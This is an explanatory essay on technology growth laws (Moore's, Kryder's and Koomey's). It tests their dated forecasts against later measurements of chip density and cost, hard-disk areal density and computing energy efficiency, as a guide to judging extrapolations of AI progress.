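# The growth laws proposed to succeed Moore's law, and what their record says about extrapolating AI progress

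## Moore's law and what it takes for a growth law to hold

A growth law is a pattern fitted to data, not a law of nature. It describes a quantity that multiplies by a fixed factor in a fixed time, for long enough that people give the pattern a name. The best-known example is Moore's law, which goes back to 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, published his observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year.

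Since 2005 engineers and journalists have proposed four more such laws as equals or successors of Moore's, covering disk storage, the energy efficiency of computers, graphics chips and quantum computers. Researchers now draw similar curves through measurements of artificial intelligence (AI), such as the length of task that an AI model can complete, and some of them extend the curves years ahead. How far to trust these extrapolations depends partly on how well the earlier laws held up. Moore's law has the longest record, but the name covers several claims, some of which have held up better than others.

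### What Moore claimed

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In 1965 most chips went into expensive machines such as missiles, and Moore, who ran research at the manufacturer Fairchild, wanted to show that they would make electronics cheap. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, because the price of the silicon and the package is spread over more components. But a larger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, and past some point the cost of discarded chips makes each component more expensive again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. That number had been growing by "a factor of two per year", and Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which implied 65,000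 components per circuit by 1975.

Moore based his forecast on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. It was also narrower than people now remember. He predicted the number of components per chip at which each component costs least, not the largest number that engineers could fit on a chip or the chip's speed.

Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the silicon on wiring and insulation. He expected at most another factor of four from cleverness, because a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already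 packed its parts about as tightly as was practical. Without further gains from cleverness, he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, doubling every year would have given 67 million by 1985, and doubling every two years about 2 million.

Moore lowered his forecast growth rate before growth had slowed, but his reason was partly wrong. Mollick (2006) found that charge-coupled memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, so the slowdown came almost at once instead of by 1980. Component counts ended up below the forecast, though the two-year doubling rate was right.

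Mollick also looked at how the law got its reputation for accuracy. Moore's 1975 graph has no points for 1965 to 1968 because, he later explained, hardly any product of those years had come close to the potential limit, and points for them would have fallen below the line. In 1977 his Intel partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in a widely read article without the qualification that it covered only "complex" circuits, and readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth.

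Popular versions then shifted toward speed, usually claiming that chip performance doubles every eighteen months. Moore's Intel colleague David House had proposed that figure for speed, reasoning that chips were gaining faster clocks as well as more components. Moore said "I never said 18 months" in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*. Other versions kept the emphasis on cost. Intel's *Press Kit* describes the number of transistors as doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) treats Moore's original observation as one about the falling cost of making a transistor.

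### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T).

T is the doubling time. People often quote yearly growth instead. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year multiplies by 1 + g, so 2^(1/T) = 1 + g, and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

A quantity growing 40% a year doubles in 2.06 years, roughly the two-year version of Moore's law. At 8% a year, doubling takes about 9 years.

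Small differences in the doubling time T compound. Over ten years, an eighteen-month doubling time gives a 102-fold increase, and a two-year doubling time gives a 32-fold one. Even careful writers give growth rates and doubling times that don't match. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* describes computing power from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s as growing 50% a year and doubling every two years. But 50% a year doubles in 1.7 years, and over two decades it gives about 3,300-fold growth, against about 1,000-fold for doubling every two years. Mollick pairs 31% a year with a 26-month doubling time for memory chips, but 31% growth compounded yearly doubles in 31 months. The two figures roughly agree only if 31% is the continuous rate r in e^(rt), for which the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or 27 months.

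Growth that looks exponential may also be the start of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling K. The standard formula is

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where m is the midpoint, the time at which the quantity reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to K · e^(r(t − m)), a pure exponential. Take a ceiling of 1,000, a midpoint at year 20 and an early doubling time of two years:

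| Year | Pure exponential | S-curve | Shortfall of the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 1.5% |
| 12 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 5.9% |
| 16 | 250 | 200 | 20% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 28 | 16,000 | 941 | 94% |

The S-curve's percentage shortfall from the exponential equals the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 6% of the ceiling the two curves differ by 6%, and real measurements often scatter by more than that. For the first twelve years, through six doublings, it would be hard to tell from the data which curve growth was following. Sixteen years later the two forecasts differ by a factor of 17. A good fit to past growth is therefore weak evidence about where the ceiling is. Better evidence usually comes from knowing what produces the growth.

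### Dennard scaling and its end

Chip engineers did know a good deal about what produced the growth. For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out the scaling rules in 1974. If every dimension of a transistor and its voltage are reduced by a factor κ, the current also falls by κ and the transistor switches κ times faster. Power is voltage times current, so each circuit uses 1/κ² as much. It also takes up 1/κ² of the area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same.

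*Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019) calculates the gains from one shrink with κ = 1.4. Circuits run 1.4 times faster on half the power and, if a given area of finished silicon costs the same as before, at half the price. Together, these gains give 5.6 times the performance per watt per dollar. While this lasted, component counts, speed, energy use and cost all improved together, so calling any of these trends Moore's law did little harm.

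Voltage could not keep shrinking with the transistor. A transistor never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. How sharply it switches depends on temperature, which does not fall as transistors get smaller. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explained that the threshold voltage had reached its lower limit, so lowering the supply voltage further merely traded speed for energy, and that the supply voltage had hardly fallen since the 130-nanometre generation. There was also a limit to how thin the insulating layer could be. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that leakage becomes serious when this layer is less than seven atoms thick.

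Designers had made matters worse by raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed. Power density peaked at about 100 watts per square centimetre, according to *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography*, more than the surface of a household light bulb's filament gives off. In 2007 clock speeds stopped rising. Manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip, which speeds up a single program only if its work can run in parallel. The speed version of Moore's law had lost what drove it, though transistor counts kept rising.

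### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

How closely chips have followed Moore's law depends on the measure. *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey, 2010) reports that transistors per chip doubled about every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006. The 2019 retrospective puts the long-run doubling time at about two years, but transistor density grew less steadily. Density doubled about every three years before the mid-1990s, while larger chips made up the difference, then every year and a half until the early 2000s, and nearly every two years after that. By 2018, Intel's processors were about fifteenfold short of Moore's projection, a gap of about four doublings, or eight years at the two-year rate.

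Instead of counting transistors, Soft Machines calculates the smallest area a transistor can occupy from the spacing of its wires and gates. On this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002 and then grew slightly more slowly. Around 2012 manufacturers began standing the transistor's channel on edge as a fin, which prolonged the trend for about a decade, but growth levels off markedly at the "2 nm" generation, whose name no longer refers to any dimension of the chip. These results differ from the 2019 figures partly because the measure misses the effect of fins and tighter layouts, which had raised the number of transistors per area almost threefold beyond what narrower spacing alone would give.

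The manufacturers' plans fit the levelling off. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, credits its 7-nanometre process with three times the logic density of its 16-nanometre one. Its 2-nanometre process, N2, entered volume production in 2025. The improved version, N2P, offers 1.15 times the chip density of the earlier N3E, assuming a mix of 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. A16, the next process, adds at most 10% more. A14 is due in 2028, with over 20% more logic density than N2. A 20% gain in three years implies a doubling time of about eleven years, and a 25% gain would still imply more than nine.

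Cost per transistor stopped following Moore's law earlier. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, it followed the law fairly well from 2004 to 2012 and then levelled off. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, dates the end of the decline to 2011 and the 28-nanometre generation. Or-Bach, a chip executive who had argued the point since 2014, cites a Google engineer who said in 2023 that cost had stayed flat ever since. It may still have fallen slightly. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that moving from TSMC's 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre process bought 56% more density for 35% more money, making each transistor roughly 15% cheaper. The firm called this the weakest gain for a major process in over fifty years.

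The cost per transistor appears to be rising in the newest generations. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on the 5-nanometre process and about $11 on the newer A16. His model relies on pieced-together data, and he is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact figures. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, explains that the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than density does. Hutcheson had championed Moore's law for over forty years, so his concession carries some weight.

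### A forecast that people worked to meet

Chipmakers worked to keep Moore's law going. "People know they have to stay on that curve to remain competitive", Moore told Scientific American in 1997, and he called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1994 the American chip industry's association wrote the idea into a roadmap, which Semiconductor Digest called "an industry standard Moore's Law". The roadmap became international in 1999.

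Competition kept firms to the pace of Moore's law, and Mollick gives an example. Around 1980, American firms tried to get ahead by using techniques meant for the next generation of memory chips in the current one, the 64K chip, and ran into delays. Japanese firms improved the designs they already had, reached the market almost two years earlier and took over that generation. Latecomers had to match falling prices without the savings of mass production, so trying to move faster than Moore's law could hurt a firm as much as falling behind it.

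Moore's law is hard to judge as a forecast because firms planned around it. Its success shows that they could reach the target at a price they were willing to pay, but not that the same regularity would have appeared without the plan. That price kept rising. Moore put Intel's research budget for 1997 at about $2.5 billion, up from $1.9 billion the year before, and said that steps the industry once took casually now needed teams of PhDs.

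But shared belief cannot be the whole explanation, because coordination can hold an industry to a pace only if physics and economics permit it. Chipmakers had good reason to want voltages to keep falling after the early 2000s, and the voltages stalled anyway. Cost per transistor has started to rise even though the AI boom has customers competing for advanced chips.

### What it means for a law to hold

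We can judge a growth law only if we know exactly what quantity it describes, what rate its author claimed, from what date later data count as a test, and who measures the quantity.

The date a law was stated matters because a fitted curve always matches the data used to fit it. Only an out-of-sample test, which compares the law with data that appeared after it was stated, can show that it predicts anything. Who does the measuring matters because the choice of data points can keep a line straight, even when made in good faith. Moore wanted to show the frontier of what was commercially available, so he left out chips that fell short of it.

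Those answers lead to four possible verdicts. A law *held* if later data kept to the claimed rate, *slowed* if the same quantity grew more slowly or stopped growing, and was *redefined* if the name survived only because people changed the quantity or the rate. It is *untestable* if nobody has specified a quantity, a rate or a starting date. All four verdicts apply to Moore's law.

| Version | Quantity and claimed rate | Test begins | Who measured | Verdict |
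|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Components per chip at lowest unit cost, doubling yearly for ten years | 1965 | Moore | Held, on chips that he selected |
| 1975 | Components on the most complex chips, doubling every two years by about 1980 | 1975 | Koomey, Soft Machines and others | Held for about three decades or more, depending on the measure, then slowed |
| Speed | Chip performance, doubling every 18 months | No agreed date | Chipmakers and benchmark testers | Slowed from the mid-2000s |
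| Cost | Cost per transistor, falling with each generation | No agreed date | Consultancies and chipmakers | Slowed to a halt around 2012, now rising |
| "New" Moore's law | The value that chips deliver, with no stated rate | None | Nobody | Untestable |

The last row is Hutcheson's proposal for what should be called Moore's law next. Mollick argues that redefinition explains much of the law's fame, because what looks like one accurate prediction is a series of different predictions, each replaced as the industry changed. Even between 1965 and 1975, the law went from describing the chip with the lowest cost per component to describing the most complex chip.

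The same questions apply to the later laws. Kryder's law concerns areal density, the number of bits stored per square inch of disk surface. A 2005 magazine article named it after Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate, and its proponents offered it as a faster parallel to Moore's law. Under Koomey's law, named in 2011, the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubles about every 1.6 years. It too began as a parallel, since Koomey found that smaller transistors improved speed and efficiency together. Under Huang's law, named in 2018 after Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, the performance of graphics chips more than doubles every two years. Its promoters presented it as the successor to Moore's law. Neven's law, which dates from 2019 and is named after Hartmut Neven, the head of Google's quantum computing laboratory, was meant as a parallel for quantum computers. Under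 it, they gain on ordinary computers at a doubly exponential rate, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

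## Kryder's law: how densely hard disks store data

Kryder's law takes its name from *Kryder's Law*, a 2005 Scientific American profile of Kryder, then Seagate's chief technology officer, by the journalist Chip Walter. A hard disk stores bits as magnetised patches on spinning platters. Walter reported that areal density had grown from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956, when the first drive appeared, to 100 billion, a 50-million-fold increase. Kryder expected hard drives to reach a trillion bits per square inch in "another six years or so".

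### A law without a rate

Walter gave no doubling time, but the 50-million-fold gain he reported over 49 years means a doubling every 23 months. His 1,000-fold gain for the latest decade and a half means a doubling about every 18 months. These rates don't support the article's subheading, which called the doubling of processor speed every 18 months a snail's pace next to the growth of disk capacity. Kryder's terabit forecast needed a tenfold gain in six years, or a doubling every 22 months.

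For a while, disk density had grown faster than chip density. In a 2001 talk, *Future Directions in Magnetic Storage Technology*, Kryder said that disk density had recently been growing by more than 100% a year. So the law got its name just after a period of unusually fast growth.

Other writers then supplied the missing rate, but they disagreed. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) put it at a factor of 1,000 every 10.5 years, or a doubling every 13 months. The same article reported that density had grown only 30% to 40% a year for the previous three years, so its version of the law was already false when published. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) put the rate at more than a doubling every two years. David Rosenthal, an engineer who has blogged about long-term data storage for many years, uses "Kryder rate" for a different quantity, the yearly fall in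 cost per byte, which need not match the growth in density.

In his talks of 2006 and 2007, Kryder himself used a growth rate of 40% a year, which doubles density in just over two years. His version is the one to test because it has a known author and date and specifies a quantity and a rate.

### Why small bits become unstable

Tiny magnetic grains coat the surface of a hard disk's platter. To write a bit, the drive's head magnetises a patch of neighbouring grains in the same direction. Physics World's *Hot time for hard disks* gives a modern bit as 42 nanometres wide and 10 long, or roughly six to eight grains by two or three. That is about 1.5 terabits per square inch.

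Engineers raise density by shrinking the patch, but they can't do it by using fewer grains, because the signal becomes too noisy to read. They have to shrink the grains. In a 2006 talk, *Seventy Years of Disk Drives*, Kryder showed what goes wrong then, using a formula for the average time τ that a grain keeps its direction before heat flips it:

τ = (1/f₀) · e^(KV / k_BT)

Here V is the grain's volume, K is the energy per unit of volume that holds the magnetisation in place, T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy), and f₀ is how often heat gives the grain a chance to flip. If f₀ is a billion times a second, as physicists often assume, a grain whose KV is 40 times k_BT keeps its magnetisation for about seven and a half years. A grain with half that volume keeps it for about half a second.

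A material with a higher K would let engineers shrink the grains without making them unstable. But a higher K also makes it harder to magnetise the grains when writing data, and a write head can produce only a limited field. Grains therefore have to be small, stable and writable, and each increase in density makes it harder to meet all three requirements.

Perpendicular recording eased the conflict. Older drives magnetised the grains along the surface of the platter. Magnetising them at right angles to the surface lets the head apply a stronger field, so manufacturers can use magnetically harder materials with smaller grains. In a 2007 talk, *Seventy Years of Magnetic Disk Drive Technology*, Kryder recalled that ten years earlier the industry had widely expected a fundamental limit at 36 gigabits (billions of bits) per square inch, yet drives had since passed 130. He thought the calculation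 had been correct for drives as engineers then designed them. They had got past the limit by changing how they scaled the parts and later by changing the direction of recording.

Kryder expected perpendicular recording to reach its limit at about one terabit per square inch, around 2012. He was nearly right about the density. Drives reached one terabit in 2015, and in 2023 the best drives with non-overlapping tracks were still at 1.2 terabits.

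### Heat-assisted recording

To increase density further, manufacturers needed a harder magnetic material. They already had a candidate in iron-platinum, which Kryder estimated could support ten times the density of the cobalt alloys in perpendicular drives, but no practical head could write to it at a drive's normal temperature.

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) gets around this by briefly heating the material to make it easier to magnetize. A laser in the head sends light through a channel to a near-field transducer, a metal antenna that concentrates the light on a spot far smaller than a lens could produce. The spot heats up to around the temperature at which iron-platinum loses its magnetism, and the head's ordinary field can then set the magnetic direction of the grains. When the spot cools, the grains become hard to remagnetize again and hold the bit.

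Kryder forecast HAMR products for 2014. According to Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap*, Seagate began saying around 2016 that high-volume production would start "next year", and said so again a year later. It then missed a target of shipping 20-terabyte HAMR drives in volume around 2020. The transducers were unreliable, the iron-platinum held up poorly under repeated heating, and too few of the finished parts worked. Seagate had to develop a second generation, which went into high-volume production in 2024.

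In *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025), Rosenthal counted 23 years between Seagate's demonstration of HAMR and the start of its deployment. A year later, in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, he put the gap at 14 years, probably counting from a 2012 laboratory demonstration at about the density of the drives now on sale. Even 14 years is a long time, but it is not unusual for storage. Tape makers demonstrated the density of their current products in 2006 and shipped it in 2022. Turning a demonstration into a product means going from one head that writes and reads a few tracks to millions of heads that do so for years, at a price customers will pay.

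### The forecasts against the products

Georg Lauhoff and his colleagues at IBM keep the most useful record for testing these forecasts. Lauhoff and Decad's *NAND, HDD and Tape Storage Technology Trends* (2024) lists the highest density in any shipped product for each year from 2008 to 2023, and later editions extend the series. IBM sells tape, which competes with disks, but Rosenthal treats the figures as authoritative.

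Kryder made his best-known forecast with Chang Soo Kim, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) examined whether any new kind of memory could displace disks by 2020. For the comparison, they assumed that disk density would keep growing about 40% a year, which would lead to a two-platter, 2.5-inch drive that held about 40 terabytes and cost about $40. PhysOrg's article on the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gave the capacity as more than 14 terabytes, but the paper's abstract gives it as 40.

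Over the eleven years from 2009 to 2020, 40% annual growth would multiply density by 40, while 8% would multiply it by only 2.3. In IBM's series, density rose from 530 gigabits per square inch in 2009 to 1,300 in 2020, a factor of 2.5, so it was about one-sixteenth of what 40% growth implied. The price forecast was off by a similar factor. The forecast drive would have cost $1 per terabyte, while the average for all disks shipped in 2020 was about $19.

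But the paper's main conclusion was right, even though disks fell far behind the assumed pace. Kryder and Kim expected disks to remain much cheaper per terabyte than any rival, and in 2020 flash memory, the chips used in phones and solid-state drives, still cost about $129 per terabyte. One reason is that flash started out so much more expensive, at thirteen times the price of disk in 2009.

The industry's own roadmap was more accurate than Kryder's forecast, but still far too high. In 2014 the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium, a group of companies in the disk business, projected that density would grow 30% a year, reaching 10 terabits per square inch and allowing 100-terabyte drives by 2025. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* reported that density was then about 0.86 terabits per square inch and growing about 15% a year. Going from 0.86 to 10 in eleven years takes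 only 25% a year, less than the projected rate. Products fell far short of even that lower rate. Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*, put the best disks of 2025 at about 2.1 terabits per square inch.

The table sets the dated forecasts beside IBM's figures, all in gigabits per square inch.

| Who and when | Target year | Forecast | Best product | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
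| Kryder, 2005 | 2009 | 400–500 | 530 | None |
| Kryder, 2006 | 2010 | 500 | 635 | None |
| Kryder, 2005 | About 2011 | 1,000 | 750 | 1.3-fold |
| Kryder, 2006 | 2014 | 2,000 | 900 | 2.2-fold |
| Kryder, 2006 | 2020 | 14,000 | 1,300 | 11-fold |
| Consortium, 2014 | 2025 | 10,000 | 2,130 | 4.7-fold |
| Kryder, 2007 | About 2026 | 50,000 | 2,130 (in 2025) | 23-fold |

Kryder's four-year forecasts came true, but his longer ones failed, and the error grew with the length of the forecast. Most of them assume the same 40% annual growth, so their failures are not independent. Growing at that rate from 133 gigabits per square inch in 2006, density would have reached about 715 in 2011 and 1,000 in 2012. Products were at 750 in both years. Density therefore kept up with Kryder's rate for about five years after he stated it, and then grew more slowly.

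The slowdown began before floods in Thailand shut disk factories in the autumn of 2011. Density grew 39% in 2009, but only 20% in 2010 and 18% in 2011. Rosenthal (2016) pointed out that the decline in cost had also begun to slow in 2010, and that disk storage in 2014 cost more than seven times what the earlier trend implied. His own forecasts have done fairly well. In another 2016 post he called the consortium's 30% unlikely and doubted that flash would become cheaper than disk for bulk storage, and both judgments still held in 2025. In *Storage Media Update* (2020) he conceded that the industry had kept cutting the cost per byte despite his pessimism, though much more slowly than before the floods.

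The industry's roadmap for flash is optimistic too. Lauhoff and Shahidi (2025), in an earlier *Data Storage Trends*, compared growth in density since 2012 with the current industry roadmaps. Disk density had grown 8% a year against a planned 15%, and flash density 33% against a planned 43%. Only tape had a roadmap in line with its record, with 27% achieved and 28% planned.

In the 2026 edition, which covers 2012 to 2025, the yearly growth rates were 8.5% for disk, 31% for flash and 19% for tape. Over thirteen years, disk grew almost threefold, flash more than thirtyfold and tape about tenfold. PhysOrg's article had predicted that flash would hit technical limits before 2020. Instead, manufacturers began stacking the memory cells in layers, so density no longer depended on shrinking each cell.

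HAMR has recently improved the disk figures. The best density rose from 1,400 gigabits per square inch in 2023 to about 1,800 in 2024 and 2,130 in 2025, or about 23% a year. Two years are too few to establish a new trend. Rosenthal expects some acceleration, but he notes that new recording technologies tend to improve quickly at first and then slow down.

### More platters

Drives kept gaining capacity while density grew slowly, partly because manufacturers put more platters in them. In 2006 a large consumer drive held 750 gigabytes on four platters. Toshiba now sells a 28-terabyte drive with eleven. That is a 37-fold increase, with a factor of 2.75 from the extra platters and about 13.6 from the greater capacity of each platter. Each of Toshiba's platters holds about 2.5 terabytes, still less than the 3 terabytes that Kryder forecast for 2014.

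Manufacturers fit the extra platters by sealing drives full of helium, which causes less friction than air and lets the platters sit closer together without overheating. Rosenthal (2016) thought that most of the capacity gains planned for 2020 would come this way. Shingled recording overlaps the tracks like roof tiles. It raised the best density in 2023 from 1,200 to 1,400 gigabits per square inch, but it makes data harder to rewrite because changing one track disturbs the next.

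Adding platters to a drive lowers the cost per bit less than raising density does. When density doubles, the same platters and heads store twice as much, and the cost per bit falls by almost half. An extra platter needs its own heads and magnetic coating, so it saves money only by sharing the motor, case and electronics. The case also limits how many platters fit. Even so, the average price of disk storage fell from $100 per terabyte in 2012 to about $15 in 2025, while density gains alone would have lowered it only to about $35. The rest of the drop probably came from sharing those parts among more platters, and from customers shifting to larger drives, which cost less per terabyte.

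Manufacturers now differ on how far to rely on adding platters. Western Digital plans drives with up to fourteen platters and Toshiba up to twelve, while Seagate is relying on HAMR. *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution* (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025), a Seagate presentation, describes the company's approach as storing more on every disk instead of adding disks. TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (2026) reports that the company is on track for more than 5 terabytes per platter, so its 50-terabyte drive should need about ten platters.

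### Physics or money

The slowdown may have had economic causes. More than 220 companies have made hard drives since 1956, according to Tom's Hardware, and only Seagate, Toshiba and Western Digital remain. Flash took over most of the consumer market, although the 2005 article had predicted that tiny disks would replace flash cards and move into phones and cameras, and that the average American consumer would own 10 to 20 drives. Disk shipments fell from 652 million drives in 2010 to 122 million in 2023, and yearly revenue fell from a peak of $37.5 billion in 2012 to about $13 billion. The smaller industry had less to spend on lasers, transducers and new alloys just as it needed them.

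Lost sales may have prolonged the slowdown in density growth, but they can't have started it. Density growth had already halved by 2010, when the industry shipped more drives than in any other year of IBM's series, and it stopped altogether in 2012, when revenue peaked.

Tape also counts against a purely economic explanation, because its density grew more than twice as fast as disk density despite a much smaller market. Cartridges for LTO, the main tape standard, brought in about $0.4 billion in 2022, against $19 billion for disks. Tape had more physical room to grow, because its bits are about a hundred times larger than disk bits and nowhere near the size at which heat erases them. The comparison somewhat favors tape, since its basic recording technology runs about eight years behind that of disks, and tape makers can borrow what disk makers have already paid to develop.

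Most likely, perpendicular recording reached its physical limit near the density that Kryder had expected, and a hard engineering problem then kept its replacement, HAMR, off the market for a decade. Economics mattered most in the meantime, because Western Digital and Toshiba could extend perpendicular recording and add platters, which was cheaper and safer than moving early to HAMR, and they still do this.

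Disks kept one large market because flash never became cheap enough to take it. In 2021, theCUBE Research's *QLC Flash HAMRs HDD* forecast that consumer flash drives would cost less per terabyte than disks by 2026, but in 2025 flash as a whole still cost more than four times as much. Data centres, which now buy most disks, want cheap capacity above all, and the AI boom has greatly increased their demand for it. *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (Shilov, 2026) reports that most of Seagate's drives are sold out through 2028. Toshiba intends to double its production capacity in 2027, according to *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom* (Shilov, 2026).

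The industry has money again, but its plans are still modest by Kryder's standard. Seagate's largest drive today holds 44 terabytes, and the company plans to pass 80 in 2031, which implies growth of about 13% a year. Western Digital hopes to go from 40 terabytes to about 100 by 2030, partly by adding three platters. Without the extra platters, its plan implies growth of about 18% a year. The industry once expected a 100-terabyte drive in 2025. It is now due around 2030 or 2031, and Toshiba plans it for "2030 and beyond". Full order books may reduce the pressure to move faster, since the three makers can sell what they already know how to build.

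## Koomey's law: how much computing a unit of energy buys

Koomey's law did worse than Kryder's, because the growth it describes had slowed about ten years before anyone published it.

Stanford energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that the number of computations a computer could perform per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009 (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, 2011). They thought engineers could beat this long-term trend by making efficiency a priority. Journalists named it Koomey's law, and the name appeared in MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011). In early 2012, Koomey said his contacts at Intel expected the trend to last at least ten more years, which would make computers about 100 times as efficient (insideHPC, *Is There a Moore's Law for Energy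 Efficiency?*, 2012).

### Measuring very different machines

Koomey and his colleagues divided the number of computations each machine could perform in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. The oldest machine in their data, the US Army's room-sized ENIAC of 1946, performed about 437 computations per kilowatt-hour. An Apple laptop from 2008 performed 1.7 quadrillion, about four trillion times as many.

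For the number of computations, they relied on ratings by the economist William Nordhaus, who had scored more than 200 computers on a common scale. For a machine he had not rated, they scaled the rating of one he had by the ratio of the two machines' results on another benchmark. This was usually a theoretical speed, because only half a dozen of the machines had results from timed tasks.

They accepted only measured figures for electricity use, because the figure printed on a computer's power supply is typically two to three times what the machine uses. An early version of the paper, which Koomey released in 2009, lists the sources of these measurements. Those for the early machines came from Army surveys. Koomey measured old personal computers himself, some at Microsoft's computer archive and some in his in-laws' basement. He opened fifteen browser windows in quick succession to push a machine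 to full load, and for some older ones he used the highest power they drew while starting up. When he had only an idle measurement, he added 20 watts.

These shortcuts hardly affect a comparison between ENIAC and a laptop, but they matter more for the trend within a single decade, when efficiency rises perhaps tenfold.

### How one line hid the break

The 2009 version fitted a straight line to the logarithm of efficiency for 76 machines, and the line accounted for 98.3% of the variation (an R² of 0.983). R² compares the scatter around the line with the total spread of the data, which here was a factor of trillions, so it was high even though the typical machine missed the line by a factor of 3.4.

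Scatter that large could hide a change in the growth rate at the end of the record. The eight computers from 2001 averaged about 1.8 times the efficiency that the line gives for their year, and the five from 2009 averaged only about 0.4 times. Both differences are smaller than the usual scatter, so neither group looks odd on a graph that covers six decades. But efficiency grew only about 7.5-fold between 2001 and 2009, when the line implied 34-fold. A line fitted to just the 30 machines from 2000 to 2009 has a doubling time of 2.6 years.

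Koomey found the same thing some years later. *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"* (Koomey, 2015) put the doubling time after 2000 at 2.7 years. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (Koomey, 2016) revised it to 2.6 and explained that the original work had not examined the years after 2000 in detail. New data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 lay almost exactly on the slower trend line. The slower rate therefore passed something close to an out-of-sample test, which the originally published rate never did.

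Over ten years the difference is large:

2^(10/1.57) ≈ 83, but 2^(10/2.6) ≈ 14.

The paper calculated doubling times for separate eras, but these did not isolate the slowdown after 2000. It found that efficiency doubled every 1.35 years for vacuum-tube computers and every 1.52 years for personal computers from 1975 to 2009. The personal-computer period combines 25 years of fast growth with nine years of slower growth.

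### Why efficiency slowed

Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionately less power. Each time a circuit switches, it uses energy proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the transistor and its wires hold per volt. Under Dennard scaling, C and V each fell by a factor of 1.4 with every generation of chips, so the energy per switch fell by a factor of about 2.7. Once the voltage stops falling, only C shrinks, and the energy per switch falls by a factor of 1.4.

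If a new generation arrives every two years, the first saving doubles efficiency about every 1.4 years and the second about every four. Koomey measured a doubling time between the two, 2.6 years, which is plausible because designers found other savings, such as replacing one fast processor with several slower ones.

Koomey dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2000, several years before clock speeds stopped rising. This order makes sense because efficiency gains slow as soon as voltage stops falling, while manufacturers can keep raising clock speeds for a few more years if they accept hotter chips.

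In 2011 Koomey had two reasons for expecting the trend to last. One was that it was older than the microchip. He told MIT Technology Review that the trend held for any technology that computes by switching electrons, because efficiency had doubled just as fast in the days of vacuum tubes. Smaller parts saved energy in both eras, but in microchips the falling voltage saved more than the shrinking itself, and voltage had its own lower limit.

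His other reason was that computers were still far from the limits of physics. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman had estimated that computers could become 100 billion times as efficient. By 2009 they had improved about 40,000-fold, which left a factor of 2.5 million, or 21 more doublings. Koomey concluded that only cleverness limited progress, not physics. But growth had already slowed by then, so the remaining room for improvement didn't show how fast efficiency would improve.

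### Measurements since the break

Later measurements mostly show that efficiency no longer grows at the 2011 rate. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) found that the maximum efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. According to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles* (2024), the study covered 9,682 machines from thirty editions of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the fastest supercomputers. At that pace efficiency grows about 21-fold in ten years, well short of the 100-fold gain that Koomey's contacts at Intel had expected.

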